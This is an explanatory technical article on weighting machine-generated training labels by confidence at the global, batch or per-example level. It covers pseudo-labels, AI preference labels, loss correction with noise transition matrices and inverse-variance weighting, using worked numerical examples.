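# Global, batch-level and per-example confidence weighting when training on machine-generated labels

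## What does it mean to set confidence per model, per batch or per example?

Confidence weighting means making some training labels count more than others, according to how likely each one is to be correct. It matters now because developers train many models on machine-generated labels, which are training targets produced by the model in training or by another model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. But some of the labels are wrong, and the developer usually cannot tell which.

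Confidence can be set once for everything a label source produces, separately for each group of inputs or training batch, or separately for each label. These options differ in how finely they set confidence, but they can overlap. A method can compute confidence for every label and still depend on one number that somebody chose for the whole dataset.

### How a machine label enters training

A classifier reads an input and returns a probability for each possible answer. Training compares those probabilities with the label through a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled answer. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. With a weight wᵢ on each of n labels, that average is

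L = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for input i, ỹᵢ is its label (the tilde is a reminder that it may be wrong) and ℓ is the loss. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, so wrong labels count for as much as right ones.

The simplest machine-generated label is a pseudo-label, a model's own prediction on unlabelled data. If an image classifier assigns a probability of 0.97 to "cat" for a photograph, "cat" becomes the target when the model trains further on it. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses the model to label a lightly altered copy of an image, then trains it to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy. The total loss is ℓₛ + λᵤ·ℓᵤ, where ℓₛ is the loss on a small set of trusted labels, ℓᵤ is the loss on the pseudo-labels, and λᵤ is the weight on ℓᵤ relative to ℓₛ.

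Labels can also come from a separate model, called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. For example, a small model might mark each step of a long calculation as valid or invalid, and a much larger model might train on those marks as though a mathematician had made them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this arrangement as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The loss has the same form when the teacher is the larger model. For example, Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used the language model Qwen3.8-27B to write 2,818 labelled rows for a decision model of about 395 million parameters.

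An AI preference label is an AI judge's verdict on which of two responses to a prompt is better. Lee and colleagues prompted a language model to answer "1" or "2" and read off the probability of each. They did this with the responses in both orders and averaged the results, because order alone can change the verdict. The average is a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4], which gives a probability to each answer; a hard label would only name response 1. A reward model, which scores responses, is then trained on this label with the loss −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the reward model's probability that response 1 is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in statistical terms that an AI proxy replaces the human comparison probability, and any bias in the proxy carries over into what the model learns.

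Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, its loss is −log σ(β·[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term in square brackets measures how far training has raised the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference. A larger strength parameter β keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller shift is enough to fit a label. Since β is inside the logarithm, changing it is not the same as multiplying the loss by a weight. The gradient of the loss also contains a per-example factor, which grows as the model's ranking of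 the pair contradicts the label more strongly. This factor doesn't measure label quality, since a mislabelled pair that the model ranks correctly gets a large one.

### A running example, and the levels

Suppose one teacher labels 1,000 inputs, half easy and half hard, with one of two answers. Its labels are correct for 95% of the easy inputs and 65% of the hard ones. Within each half, the two answers are equally common and equally prone to error. Overall, 475 + 325 = 800 labels are correct, or 80%, and 175 of the 200 wrong labels are on hard inputs. It is often easier to work with reliability, a, which is twice the probability of being correct minus one, so that 0 is a coin toss and 1 is always correct. Here a is 0.9 for the easy half, 0.3 for the hard half and 0.6 for the whole set.

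The numbers are invented, but a gap of this size is plausible. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had AI judges compare pairs of school texts twice, reversing the order the second time. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times on 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, and on 66% of the closest pairs. These rates measure consistency rather than correctness, so they are only loosely comparable to the numbers in the example.

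At the global level, which some writers call the model level, the developer uses one number for all 1,000 labels, such as a confidence of 0.8 or a noise rate (the fraction of wrong labels) of 0.2. At the group level, the developer uses one setting for each class, topic or context, which separates easy examples from hard ones only to the extent that difficulty varies by topic. Group settings are useful because the same annotator can be dependable on some types of prompt and poor on others, which is why Liu and colleagues call a single reliability number per annotator restrictive. They are writing about people, but the point also applies to AI judges.

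At the batch level, the training code computes one setting for each batch, either from that batch or from a running average over several. With shuffled data, the result is close to the global number. In a random batch of 100 labels from the example, the average probability of being correct will nearly always fall between 0.77 and 0.83, because easy and hard inputs appear in almost equal numbers. A batch setting is more useful when the average changes during training, as it does when a model trains on its own predictions and those predictions improve.

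Setting confidence per example gives each label its own weight. In the example, that could mean 0.95 for easy inputs and 0.65 for hard ones, if some signal distinguishes them.

### Measuring confidence, fixing the settings, applying the result

A full description of a method includes where it measures confidence and how it applies that measurement, as well as the level. FixMatch, for example, measures confidence on each image separately, as the largest class probability. Images with a probability at or above a cut-off get weight 1, and the rest get weight 0. Sohn and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.95 for every dataset except ImageNet. Because FixMatch uses a global cut-off to set per-example weights, neither "global" nor "per-example" fully describes it.

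In the running example, that cut-off would keep the 500 easy labels, about 25 of which would be wrong, provided the teacher's confidence matched its accuracy. If the teacher gave every label a confidence of 0.96, it would keep all 1,000, including the 200 wrong ones.

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys the main ways to apply confidence. Loss reweighting multiplies each label's loss. Sample selection trains on some labels and discards others, as a cut-off does. Label refurbishment replaces the label with a mixture, α·(given label) + (1 − α)·(the model's own prediction), where α is the confidence in the given label. Loss correction builds estimated error rates into the loss formula. These methods behave differently even with the same confidence value. For example, a weight of 0.65 on the hard label "yes" still pulls the student towards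 complete certainty in "yes", but less strongly, whereas a soft label of 0.65 for "yes" pulls it towards a probability of 0.65 and back down if it goes higher.

| Method | Where it measures confidence | Level of the setting | How it applies confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch cut-off | Each image | Global (0.95) | Keep or drop |
| FixMatch λᵤ | Nowhere; the developer chooses it | Global (1) | Weight against trusted labels |
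| Soft AI preference label | Each pair of responses | No separate setting | Soft label |
| Correction with one noise rate | A checked sample, or the whole dataset | Global | Loss correction |
| Refurbishment with a separate α for each label | Each label | Per-example | Mixture of label and prediction |

### When one global weight changes nothing

Suppose the developer estimates that 80% of the labels are right and multiplies the loss on all 1,000 by 0.8. Because every term shrinks by the same factor, wrong labels count for as much relative to right ones as they did before, and the same parameters minimize the loss.

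What changes, at most, is the speed of training. In plain stochastic gradient descent the update is the learning rate times the gradient, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) sets out, so a weight of 0.8 with a learning rate of 0.01 is the same thing as no weight with a learning rate of 0.008. Under Adam, a widely used optimizer, even that effect disappears. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, m, by the square root of a running average of its square, v. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out that a constant factor c therefore cancels: c·m/√(c²·v) = m/√v. (The cancellation is exact except for a tiny constant that guards against division by zero.)

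The global weight starts to matter when the loss contains another term. In FixMatch that is the trusted-label term, and λᵤ sets how much the pseudo-labels count relative to it. The other term can also be a regularizer, such as a penalty on large parameters, which becomes relatively stronger when the label loss is scaled down. DPO trained only on AI preference labels has no separate term. Its pull towards the reference model is part of the loss being weighted, so a global weight only rescales the whole loss, whereas changing β does more than that.

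A loss correction can also use a global noise rate. For binary labels with a noise rate of 0.2, the "backward" correction in the survey by Song and colleagues replaces the loss on each label with 1.33 times that loss minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over the label errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels, as long as every label has the same 20% chance of being wrong.

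### How the errors are spread

That last condition is called uniform noise. Every label is equally likely to be wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Under class-dependent noise, the errors depend on the true class, so a dog might be labeled "cat" more often than "fish". Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the input itself. The running example is instance-dependent, but this is visible only when the inputs are sorted by difficulty, because every class has the same 20% error rate.

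The noise rate alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of their training labels with random wrong options, accuracy fell by 3.4 points from 86.9%. Replacing 20% with the option that clean models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and they chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which if anything exaggerates the gap.

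Errors in real machine-generated labels do not look uniform. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined language-model labels for names and terms in text. Most errors on a biomedical dataset were missed mentions in every set of labels, while the mix of errors on a news dataset changed with the prompt. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that the reliability of AI judges depends on the quality being judged, such as coherence or consistency, and on properties of the text, though the text properties predicted the difficult cases only modestly. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats random label flips as the artificial case, including them at a 15% noise rate only for comparison with errors that depend on the sample.

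### Calibration, bias and variance

A label source is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of labels that are correct, so about 80% of the labels with confidence 0.8 are right. Per-example weights also require confidence to separate right labels from wrong ones. A teacher that gave each of the 1,000 labels in the running example a confidence of 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help tell the easy half from the hard half. Confidence often differs little between right and wrong labels. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), the average confidence of a Gemma model judging search results was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. With those values as weights, an average wrong label would count for 98% as much as an average right one.

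Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, cite evidence that skewed confidence values harm the classifier trained on them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the weak teacher's calibration limits the strong student's calibration.

Training can miss its target through variance or bias. Variance is the scatter that comes from which labels happen to be drawn and the chance errors in them, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. Bias is the error that remains however many labels are collected. AI judges show both. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave a judge the same comparisons repeatedly and found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Voting reduces that instability, but no number of votes removes a judge's systematic preference for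 longer answers, one of the biases that *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists from earlier work.

Weighting can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes this trade-off for weights that correct a mismatch between training and test inputs. The exact weights are unbiased but unstable in small samples. Raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1 makes them more stable but adds some bias. At λ = 0 every weight is 1, and at λ = 1 the exact per-example weights are unchanged. Confidence weights involve a similar trade-off. Dropping the hard half of the running example removes 175 of the 200 errors, but it also removes half the labels, and the student never trains on a hard input.

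## When does weighting each label separately reduce error?

Separate weights reduce error when labels differ widely in reliability and the developer can estimate those differences well. They help most with small label sets, where random error matters more than bias. Estimating an average from noisy binary labels is a good test case because there are simple formulas for the best weights and for the error added by using the wrong ones.

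### The best weights for an average

Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the running example are questions that two chatbots, A and B, have answered, and each label names the better answer. A label for A counts as +1 and a label for B as −1. The developer wants to know θ, the average if every label were correct. θ is 0 if each chatbot gives the better answer to half the questions, and 0.2 if A gives the better answer to 60% of them.

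A label that is correct with probability p has an average value of pθ − (1 − p)θ = aθ, where a = 2p − 1 is its reliability. Less reliable labels therefore contain less signal but have about the same variance. In a near-even contest, every label is +1 about as often as −1, so its variance is close to 1.

Assume that label errors are independent and that θ is the same for easy and hard questions. The weighted sum of the labels, Σwᵢỹᵢ, then averages θ·Σwᵢaᵢ, so dividing by Σwᵢaᵢ gives an unbiased estimate:

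θ̂ = Σwᵢỹᵢ / Σwᵢaᵢ, with variance Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢaᵢ)²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σwᵢaᵢ)² ≤ Σwᵢ² · Σaᵢ². The variance is therefore at least 1/Σaᵢ², and it reaches that minimum when each wᵢ is proportional to aᵢ. In the running example, a is 0.9 for easy labels and 0.3 for hard ones, so an easy label should get three times the weight of a hard one.

| Weights | Easy : hard | Effective number of labels | Effective noise rate | Variance × n | Easy half's share of the signal |
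|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 : 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 2.78 | 75% |
| Keep only the easy half | 1 : 0 | 500 | 5% | 2.47 | 100% |
| Confidence, p | 0.95 : 0.65 | 966 | 17.2% | 2.40 | 81% |
| Reliability, a | 3 : 1 | 800 | 12.5% | 2.22 | 90% |
| Correct each label by 1/a, then average | 1 : 3 | 800 | 27.5% | 6.17 | 50% |

The effective number of labels is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight on each label, and it falls as the weights become more uneven. *Batch Inverse-Variance Weighting* (Mai, Khamies and Paull, 2021) applies this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to training batches. The effective noise rate is the share of the total weight that sits on wrong labels. The variance is 1 / [effective number × (1 − 2 × effective noise rate)²].

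Keeping only the easy half discards 500 labels that still contain some information. Weighting by confidence, p, keeps them but gives the two halves weights that are too similar. Under that rule, a label no better than a coin toss would get a weight of 0.5, when it should get 0. The weight 2p − 1 corrects this, and CW-PO, a preference-training method, uses a weight of this form. With the best weights, the 1,000 noisy labels are as useful as 450 perfect ones, compared with 360 under equal weights. The gain is equivalent to having 25% more labels.

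Multiplying each label by 1/a gives an unbiased estimate but by far the highest variance. Dividing a hard label by 0.3 turns ±1 into ±3.33, which restores the right average but multiplies the variance by 11. Averaging equally then lets the noisiest labels dominate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses a more general correction that subtracts an annotator's false-positive rate and divides by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. When both kinds of error are equally common, that gap is the reliability a. The sampling error in the paper's bound grows with the average of 1/gap, and the paper chooses weights across annotators to reduce the variance. In the chatbot example, the best weight on a corrected label is a², which gives the original label a weight of a² × 1/a = a. The high variance therefore comes from averaging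 equally after the correction.

Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020), in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, derived the same rule for training losses. They assume that each example comes from either the true distribution or noise, and show that the best weight is proportional to the probability that it comes from the true distribution. This differs from the probability that the label is correct. A two-way label that is right 65% of the time behaves like a true label 30% of the time and a coin toss the other 70%, so its weight should be 0.3. Their derivation also assumes that every example's loss has the same variance and that noise adds a constant to the average loss, whatever the model predicts. Random labels add a constant when the loss is the error rate, but not when it is cross-entropy, because they then pull predictions towards 0.5.

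The gain may be smaller in practice than in theory. Chiu and colleagues studied self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces suspect labels with the model's own predictions and weights examples by confidence. In an earlier ablation, almost all of the method's benefit came from replacing labels. Chiu and colleagues suspected that weighting helped so little because the model was poorly calibrated, so they added mixup, which trains on blends of two images and tends to improve calibration. On the image dataset CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, accuracy rose from 92.64% to 94.15%. With the same mixup setting and 80% noise, it fell from 78.58% to 74.45%. Mixup also changes training in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of better weights.

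The best weights are more uneven when one side wins much more often than the other. The variance of a label is 1 − a²θ², so more reliable labels vary less and are also more informative, and the best weight is a/(1 − a²θ²). If A wins 90% of the time, θ is 0.8 and an easy label should count about six times as much as a hard one.

### How accurate the weights have to be

In practice, the developer has to estimate reliability. Suppose each weight is aᵢ(1 + eᵢ), where the errors eᵢ average 0, have a standard deviation of c, and are independent of the labels and of the true reliabilities. Over many labels, the errors cancel in Σwᵢaᵢ but increase Σwᵢ², so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + c².

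Equal weights give a variance of (1 + CV²) times the minimum, where CV is the coefficient of variation of a, its standard deviation divided by its mean. Per-example weights therefore have lower variance than equal weights only when c, their typical error, is below CV. In the running example, a has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the break-even point is 0.5. Weights with a typical error of 30% give a variance of 2.42/n, which keeps most of the gain. At 50% there is no gain, and at 100% the variance is 4.44/n, compared with 2.78/n for equal weights.

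The margin is much smaller when a varies less between labels. If a were 0.7 for half the labels and 0.5 for the rest, perfect weights would lower the variance by less than 3%, and errors of 17% in the weights would cancel that benefit.

The best weights in the running example take only two values, so a developer who can tell easy questions from hard ones needs to estimate two numbers rather than 1,000. If the developer checks 100 labels in each half, the estimated reliability of the hard half will typically be off by about a third. This error raises the variance only about 1% above the minimum, because the weights affect the variance only through their ratio, which doesn't have to be exact. Per-example weights are worth the extra difficulty only when reliability varies a lot within the groups that the developer can identify.

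*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where group weights are enough. A learner estimates an average over many rounds, and each round's data mixes natural examples with examples generated from the previous round's estimate. The learner knows which round an example came from, but not whether it is natural. Equal weights are unbiased, but if all the data after the first round is generated, the variance rises towards π²/6 (about 1.64) times the variance from using the first round alone. Extra weight on the first round also beats equal weights for some mixtures that still contain natural data.

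The break-even rule fails if errors in the weights are correlated with the labels. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows that a weighted average of values v then has a bias of about Cov(w, v)/E[w], the covariance between weights and values divided by the average weight. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a label for A counts as +1 and a label for B as −1. If the teacher is overconfident whenever it picks A, so that labels for A get 10% more weight and labels for B get 10% less, the weighted average is 0.1 instead of 0. With 1,000 labels, chance would typically move it by only about 0.03.

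Correlation can also put extra weight on mistakes without favouring either chatbot. Suppose that in the running example the teacher is as confident in its wrong answers to hard questions as in its answers to easy ones. Those 175 wrong labels then get a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.3, and the effective noise rate rises to 25.5%, above the 20% under equal weights.

Kim and Sandholm tested weighting on 10,000 poker hands involving the AI player Pluribus, giving less weight to hands whose estimated value was more uncertain. The standard error of Pluribus's average winnings fell from 99 to 75 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so weighting would need 43% fewer hands to reach the original standard error. The estimated bias was only 3 thousandths. Their statistical model computes uncertainty from the inputs alone, which supports treating weights and values as uncorrelated. That assumption is harder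 to defend for a classifier, because its confidence comes from the same output as its label.

### When weighting changes what the student learns

The calculation also assumed that A does equally well on easy and hard questions. If A's average is θ_E on easy questions and θ_H on hard ones, the overall average is 0.5·θ_E + 0.5·θ_H. With weights proportional to reliability, the estimate converges to 0.9·θ_E + 0.1·θ_H, because easy labels have three times the weight and three times the signal. Equal weights are also biased, since they give 0.75·θ_E + 0.25·θ_H. Of the options in the table, only the individual correction by 1/a gives both halves the correct coefficient of 0.5.

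More labels reduce the variance but not this bias. With 1,000 labels, reliability weights have a lower mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) than equal weights only if A's win rates on easy and hard questions differ by less than about 4 percentage points. Equal weights are best for differences between about 4 and 12 points, and the individual correction is best above that. With 100,000 labels, these limits shrink to about 0.4 and 1.2 points. A developer with many labels and good estimates of reliability therefore has more reason to correct for noise instead of weighting by confidence.

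The damage is smaller for a student model than for a single average, because the model is more flexible. *WIMLE* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents on model-generated experience, proves that strictly positive weights leave the ideal solution unchanged. Similarly, if a classifier can fit every input separately, a positive weight that depends only on the input doesn't change the best prediction for that input, because it multiplies the whole loss there. A weight of 0, however, removes the input from training.

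Real students share what they learn across inputs because their capacity and data are limited. This sharing gives heavily weighted inputs more influence on the result, and the reduction in variance depends on it too. If a student learned about easy and hard questions entirely separately, all the weights within each half would be equal and would have no more effect than a global weight.

Weights also can't remove an error that all the labels share. Suppose the teacher favours longer answers and A's are longer, so that 5% of all labels switch from B to A, at the same rate for easy and hard questions. That adds 0.1 to the average label in each half, and so to every weighted average of the two. Hanada and Futami similarly point out that when annotators tend to answer "positive", neither more examples nor a majority vote necessarily removes the bias.

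### What a lower noise rate leaves out

*MAST* (Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument for confidence weights. Its system finds animal sounds in field recordings. A detector trained on a small expert-labelled set marks sounds in unlabelled audio, and a new detector trains on those marks, with each clip's detection loss weighted by the average confidence of its marks. The paper proves that if the probability of error falls as confidence rises, this weighting can't raise the effective noise rate and will usually lower it.

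The proof uses the Chebyshev sum inequality. When one list of numbers rises as another falls, the average of their products is no larger than the product of their averages. Here the two lists are the weights and the error probabilities. In the running example, weighting by confidence lowers the noise rate from 20% to 17.2%. Confidence must rank labels correctly but need not be calibrated, so the result still holds for a teacher that is overconfident about everything.

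However, the noise rate is an incomplete measure of label quality. Minimizing it alone would mean keeping only the most confident labels, no matter how few. In the table, keeping only the easy half gives the lowest noise rate but a higher variance than weighting by confidence or by reliability. The result also doesn't address the shift towards easy inputs, which in sound detection could mean learning mostly from loud, clear calls.

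Missed sounds are a further problem, because a sound that the first detector never marks has no label to weight. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure can't recover systematic misses by itself. In their main results, the new training round improved detection on unfamiliar days and sites. On new days in the rainforest, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.43 to 0.56. The baseline had no extra training, so this comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

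### Inverse-variance weights in regression

When labels are numbers, such as a person's age, noise usually adds scatter without shrinking the signal. The best weight is then 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the label's error. For linear models, this follows from the Gauss–Markov theorem. *WIMLE* uses the theorem to show that when the model predicting future rewards is linear, inverse-variance weights give the parameter estimates with the lowest variance among linear unbiased estimates. *Deep Bayesian Self-Training* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Calivá and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to classification and gave less weight to more uncertain pseudo-labels.

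Plain inverse-variance weights can make neural network training unstable. A label with a variance of 0.001 gets 1,000 times the weight of a label with a variance of 1, so a single nearly perfect label can take over a batch. The average weight also changes from batch to batch, which changes the size of the training steps. Mai and colleagues address both problems with this loss for a batch:

L = Σ ℓₖ/(σₖ² + ε) ÷ Σ 1/(σₖ² + ε)

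The constant ε caps the weight of nearly perfect labels, and a larger ε brings the weights closer to equal. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the overall scale steady. The method therefore combines a per-example weight with a batch-level setting. As a side effect, a poor label counts for more in a batch of poor labels than in a batch of good ones, but random shuffling keeps this effect small. The method still outperformed equal weights with batches as small as 16.

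Mai and colleagues tested batch-normalized weights on predicting ages from photographs and hourly bicycle rentals from weather and time data. They added noise to the labels and gave the training code each label's true noise variance. In one setting for the age task, the test error was 0.46 with batch-normalized weights, 0.50 with the best of four cut-offs on the variance, 0.56 with equal weights, and 0.99 with plain inverse-variance weights. Training on clean labels gave 0.25. When more of the labels were nearly perfect but the average noise was unchanged, the error fell to 0.33 with batch-normalized weights and was 0.55 with equal weights, while training with plain inverse-variance weights diverged.

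These results fit the break-even rule. With equal weights, only the average noise affected the error, and the advantage of weighting grew as noise levels varied more between labels. Errors of about a third in the supplied variances did little harm, but with larger errors the benefit disappeared on the age task and shrank on the bicycle task. The experiments don't test for bias, because the added noise was unrelated to the input. The paper warns that if some kinds of input have noisier labels, weighting could add to the harm by making the model learn those inputs more slowly.

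Outside such experiments, the variances have to be estimated, and one approach is to train the network to predict the noise level for each input. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, explain that in regression this automatically divides each squared error by twice the predicted variance. They built a version for classification and tested it on two image datasets, leaving four of the ten classes clean and flipping between 10% and 60% of the labels in the others. This version was significantly more accurate than a model that assumed the same noise level for every input. But the noise depended only on the class, so the result doesn't show that a setting finer than one per class was needed.

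Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, list overfitted variances and unstable optimization among the problems that remain when one network learns predictions and variances together. They recommend training the prediction network first and then fitting the variances on held-out data. Overfitting matters for weighting because a network that has memorized a wrong label will predict a low variance for it, which gives that label a high weight.

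### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. A forecaster with several predictions of inflation can average them equally or give more weight to the sources with better records. In theory the best weights depend on the variances of the sources' errors and the correlations between them, but in practice equal weights often do as well or better, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of evidence and concludes that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

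The usual explanation is estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier work in which the estimated weights were often further from the true optimum than equal weights were. The possible gain is often small, so even modest errors can cancel it. This is the same comparison as c against CV in the labelling example.

Qian and colleagues add that forecasters usually discard poor sources before comparing methods, so the remaining sources are similar in quality, which favours equal weights. The relationship between sources and outcomes can also change, which makes weights based on old data misleading. They don't regard the simple average as safe in general, because adding one poor or redundant source can change its performance considerably. Their method includes the simple average as a candidate, so it can use the data to favour that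 average when more elaborate weights are too hard to estimate accurately.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, instead blame the standard procedure of fitting each model first and estimating the weights afterwards. They show that after this procedure, the usual tests of forecast accuracy have little power to detect a real improvement. In one simulation the best weight on the first model was 0.25, but with fewer than 1,000 observations the test rejected equal weights less than half the time. They argue that estimating the models and weights together avoids the puzzle, and show this on daily stock-market returns.

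The two explanations are compatible, since estimation error can shrink a gain and a test with low power can then fail to detect what is left. Low power is also a concern for label weighting, because even the best weights in the running example lower the variance by only a fifth. A researcher repeating the whole experiment would need more than 600 independent runs of each method to detect that difference reliably, so a comparison with three or five runs could easily miss it.

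Estimation error may be a bigger problem for labels than for forecasts. A forecaster sees the outcomes and can score each source many times, but a developer usually sees each machine-generated label once and never learns whether it was right. The forecasting evidence is therefore most relevant to weights for whole label sources or groups, because a developer can measure their reliability on a checked sample. Per-label weights depend on a confidence signal that has to work for labels nobody has checked.

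## Should label noise be corrected with one rate or judged label by label?

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong may still know how often a label source makes each kind of mistake. Loss correction builds those error rates into the loss and treats all labels of the same class alike. Other methods judge each label during training and give less weight to suspicious ones. In experiments on image classifiers, judging labels separately tends to work best when errors are random. Correction can work better when a large share of one class consistently gets the same wrong label. The two approaches overlap, because many methods that judge labels separately still depend on an overall noise rate.

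### The transition matrix and backward correction

The entry in row i and column j of the noise transition matrix, T, is the probability that an example of true class i gets label j, so each row sums to 1. If a teacher labels 15% of dogs "cat" and 5% "fish", the row for dogs is 0.15, 0.80, 0.05, with columns in the order cat, dog, fish. The off-diagonal entries are the error rates, and there are 90 of them for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. The matrix describes only class-dependent noise, so every dog has the same 15% chance of being labelled "cat", however clear or blurred the photograph.

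In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) worked out the correction for two classes, + and −. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a true + gets the label −, and ρ₋ the chance of the opposite error. For a given label y, the corrected loss is

ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ)·ℓ(y) − ρᵧ·ℓ(−y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

where ℓ(y) is the ordinary loss on that label and ℓ(−y) is the loss on its opposite. When both rates are 20%, this gives 1.33·ℓ(y) − 0.33·ℓ(−y), the formula from the first section. To check it, take an input whose true answer is "yes". Its label is "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, so the average coefficient on ℓ(yes) is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the coefficient on ℓ(no) is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The errors cancel on average, although nobody has identified a single wrong label. Robust DPO applies the same formula to preference pairs.

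The denominator shrinks as the error rates grow, which makes the corrected loss more sensitive to chance. In the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the model-complexity term is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 1.67 when both rates are 20% and 5 when both are 40%.

They also show that weighting each class can replace the correction when the goal is only to choose the right class. Positive labels get a weight of (1 + ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 and negative labels get (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. If the teacher mislabels 30% of true positives and 10% of true negatives, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If both error rates are the same, as in the running example, the weights are equal and have no effect.

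In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended the correction to any number of classes. Their backward correction multiplies the list of losses for every possible label by the inverse of T. If T is close to having no inverse, small errors in T become large errors in the loss, so they suggest first mixing T with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming less noise.

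Another weakness of backward correction is that the loss can become negative. With 20% error rates, a student that gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it was shown has a corrected loss of about −1.5, and the loss falls without limit as the probability approaches 1. A network that can memorize its training set can keep lowering the loss by assigning higher probabilities to all the labels it was shown, including the wrong ones.

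### Forward correction

Forward correction changes the prediction that goes into the loss function, but not the function itself. Suppose the student assigns probability p to the true answer being "yes". If the label is wrong 20% of the time whichever answer is true, the chance that the label is "yes" is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the loss on the label "yes" is −log(0.2 + 0.6p). Training fits the adjusted prediction, 0.2 + 0.6p, to the noisy labels. After training, the developer uses p itself.

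The loss now stays between 0.22 and 1.61, so a single label that contradicts a confident prediction has a limited effect. The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction because the corrected loss no longer equals the clean loss on average. However, a sufficiently flexible network that minimizes the corrected loss also minimizes the clean loss. In the experiments by Patrini and colleagues, forward correction still did better than backward correction.

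Forward correction also weights labels differently, even though T is the same for all of them. Each label's gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 0.6p/(0.2 + 0.6p), where p is the probability that the student gives to the label. That factor is 0.73 when p is 0.9 and 0.23 when p is 0.1, so one global noise rate produces per-example weights that are larger for labels the student already agrees with.

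### One noise rate in the running example

In the running example, the overall noise rate is 20%, so the overall reliability is 0.6 and the correction divides the average label by 0.6. If A's true average is θ on every kind of question, the average label is 0.9θ on easy questions and 0.3θ on hard ones. The correction changes these to 1.5θ and 0.5θ. The overall average is then θ, which is correct, but the correction overstates θ on the easy half and understates it on the hard half.

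Suppose A gives the better answer to 60% of the questions in each half. Labels corrected with one rate would put A's win rate at 65% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, so a developer might conclude that A has trouble with hard questions. The overall figure is also wrong if A's true win rate differs between the halves, because the correction still gives easy questions three times as much signal as hard ones, as equal weights do. Using separate error rates of 5% for easy questions and 35% for hard ones would fix both problems but increase variance, as derived in the previous section.

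A student that predicts each answer separately has the same problem with its probabilities. If the true chance of "yes" is 70%, forward correction with a 20% rate leads it to predict 80% on an easy input and 60% on a hard one. Both predictions are above 50%, so the student still chooses the right answer each time. The error would therefore show up in a calibration test but not in test-set accuracy.

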